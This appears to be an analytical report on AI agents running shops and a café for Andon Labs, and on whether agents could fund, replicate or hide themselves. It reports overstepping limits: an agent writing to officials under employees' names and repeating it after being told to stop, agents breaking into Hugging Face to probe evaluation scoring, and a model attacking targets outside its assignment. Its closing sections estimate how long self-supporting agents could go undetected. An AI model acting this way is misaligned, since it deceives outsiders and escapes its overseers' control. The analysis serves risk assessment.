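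*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November, with fewer than 10 sales on most days. By then Andon Labs had switched Mona to an OpenAI model, and Mona was ordering too little instead of too much. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a second-hand account from a Vietnamese news site, describes an empty display case. Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because some of it went to waste, so people who came in for lunch left again.

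The 2026 agents therefore share some but not all of the 2025 agent's weaknesses. Pricing below cost had become much less common by the end of Project Vend. But Luna lost track of its attendance policy, much as the earlier agent resumed discounts within days of ending them, and its leniency towards latecomers resembles the earlier agent's generosity to customers. Losing track of earlier decisions would seriously hinder replication, since an agent would have to remember for months which accounts it held, under what names, and when each bill was due. Better record-keeping tools might fix much of this without changing the model.

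### Accounts and identities

In Stockholm, an AI agent called Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website. It could do so because the site didn't require BankID, the electronic identification widely used in Sweden, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026). The first application included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision, but Mona eventually got the permit. The agent made up for a poor first attempt by trying again, at an office that allowed it to and didn't check who was applying.

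Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing authority in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This episode came closer to using a false identity than any other in the shop trials. However, signing an email with somebody's name is much easier than passing a bank's identity checks, and Mona used the names of real people at a company that was openly running the café.

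The other accounts also had a company behind them. Electricity suppliers and wholesalers could expect Andon Labs to pay, and Luna had a corporate credit card. The shop trials are therefore useful evidence about the steps that follow an identity check, such as ordering and paying bills, but not about whether an agent could pass the check.

AI Village, a public project that gives agents their own accounts on the open web, provides a small example of how strangers react to agents. In 2025 its agents infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him an unsolicited email of thanks. Willison objects to such experiments because they take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, and he wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. The agents evidently had no trouble sending the email, but if an agent were trying to stay unnoticed, any irritated recipient might report it,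 and a money-making scheme could involve thousands of recipients.

### Whether the agents could pay for themselves

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. Neither of the 2026 shops comes close to covering them. Luna's revenue roughly equalled the cost of running the model, before any rent, wages or stock. In Stockholm, running the model costs at least as much as the shop takes in on many days, according to Tuutti.

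An agent that only had to support itself would be unlikely to open a café, since an online business has no rent or baristas to pay for. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the hardware prices that Air and colleagues give, running one of their smaller models costs $168 to $336 a week, so $200 would cover one copy at the lower price, with $32 left over, but not at the higher one. However, the $200 is revenue rather than profit, and it comes from a single week. A site that pays for posts might also treat 2,000 of them in a week as spam.

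Qu and colleagues find limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, on which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. That result predates the models in the 2026 shops and is probably out of date. They also note that costs are falling quickly, with one developer reporting about a dollar an hour for its model. Cheaper computing could therefore let an agent break even without any improvement in its software time horizon or business skills.

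Training may also hold the shop agents back. Anthropic suspects that many of Project Vend's problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, says that more ruthless models made more money in its tests. If so, an agent with the same skills but a less obliging character could earn more than the trials suggest.

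### Beside the software horizons

METR's horizons for larger Claude models of about the same date give a rough idea of the software ability behind most of these trials.

| Trial | Model | 50% software horizon | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | probably 1.5 to 5 hours, judging by Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 | few loss-making weeks by the end |
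| Andon Market (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Fable 5 in July | about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 | budget down by almost $40,000 in five months |
| Andon Café (2026) | Gemini, later an OpenAI model | unknown | no profit after seven months |

Models with longer time horizons got better results within Project Vend but worse ones afterwards, when the businesses were harder to run. The first business was a fridge in an office full of curious customers, while Andon Market has to attract shoppers from the street and pay San Francisco rent. Because Andon Labs deliberately made the task harder as models improved, the table can't show whether business ability is growing at the same rate as software ability.

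A loss by itself also doesn't show that agents are worse at business than at software. Five months of a full-time manager's work is about 835 hours. Extrapolating the curve for Opus 4.6 to a software task that long gives a success rate of about 8%, although this is far longer than any task METR has used. Project Vend was less work, but even an hour per working day adds up to about 21 hours in a month. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed at a 21-hour software task about 7% of the time.

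The small mistakes are better evidence of a gap, because the same curve predicts 97% success on one-minute tasks, and anyone can see within a minute that selling a $15 drink for $100 is a good deal. But at that rate an agent would still make about three errors in every hundred decisions, and a shopkeeper makes hundreds of decisions a month. To know whether the agent did worse than the curve predicts, we would also need to count the decisions it got right. METR's claim that agents do worse in messy settings is probably correct, but the vending machine anecdotes are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

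A better test would have a person run the same shop with the same budget and tools. If the person also lost money, the location or the business idea would explain the loss. If the person made a profit working a few hours a week, the agent's failure would look much worse than the 835-hour calculation implies.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. In September, AISI reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in some test runs.

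The Hugging Face case is the stronger evidence that technical skill transfers from tests to the real world, because the target was a working company's systems, not an environment built for a benchmark. It supports the argument that an agent might obtain computers through software skill alone. It also counterbalances the evidence from the shops, where the same generation of models struggled to order the right amount of bread.

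But breaking into a company is only part of what that route requires. The agents were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, so they already had computers to run on, and somebody else was paying for them. They didn't need to rent a server, open an account or pass an identity check. The break-in therefore isn't evidence that they could do any of these things or keep running without OpenAI's support.

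It also isn't evidence that the agents couldn't set up copies of themselves elsewhere, because they didn't attempt it and had no obvious reason to while trying to understand a scoring system. The evidence from the shops has the same limitation, since Luna and Mona were asked to make a profit and nobody asked them to find their own computers.

### Biases in the record

All the shop trials involve one company, Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the startup. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to agents. The company has an interest in showing that agents can run a business, but an amusing failure also brings publicity, so it is unclear which way these incentives distort the results.

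Human help makes the agents look more capable than they are. Without Andon Labs, Luna would have had no lease, no legal way to employ anyone and nobody to correct its mistakes about labour law. The experimenters also made things harder by withholding payment tools or choosing a business with high fixed costs. Reporting only the final balance would hide both effects. A log of every intervention, noting what would have happened without it, would be more useful.

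Failures are also more memorable than successes. The café's baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Routine successes, such as a correct order that arrives on time or a working electricity contract, don't get this kind of attention. These reports also rarely give counts with a known total, and one of the few that they do give, 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, describes the employee rather than the agent.

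The public record of break-ins and agents running without permission has a different bias, because it includes only the cases that somebody detected and disclosed. Nobody knows what share of incidents investigators find. Five known cases would mean about fifty in all if they find one in ten, but only ten if they find half. The detected cases are also likely to be the clumsier ones, since an agent that rented a server and paid on time would look much like any other customer. Anyone judging by the detected cases may therefore underestimate how well agents can hide.

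The lack of a publicly known self-supporting agent is only limited evidence that none exists. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such agents there might be and how long they might have been operating. If a single agent had a 10% chance of being discovered each month, it would have a 28% chance of going unnoticed for a year. If there were twenty agents, each with the same independent chance of discovery, the chance that all of them would stay hidden for six months would be less than one in 100,000. On these assumptions, a large and long-lived population would very probably have been noticed, but one or two recent agents could easily have been missed.
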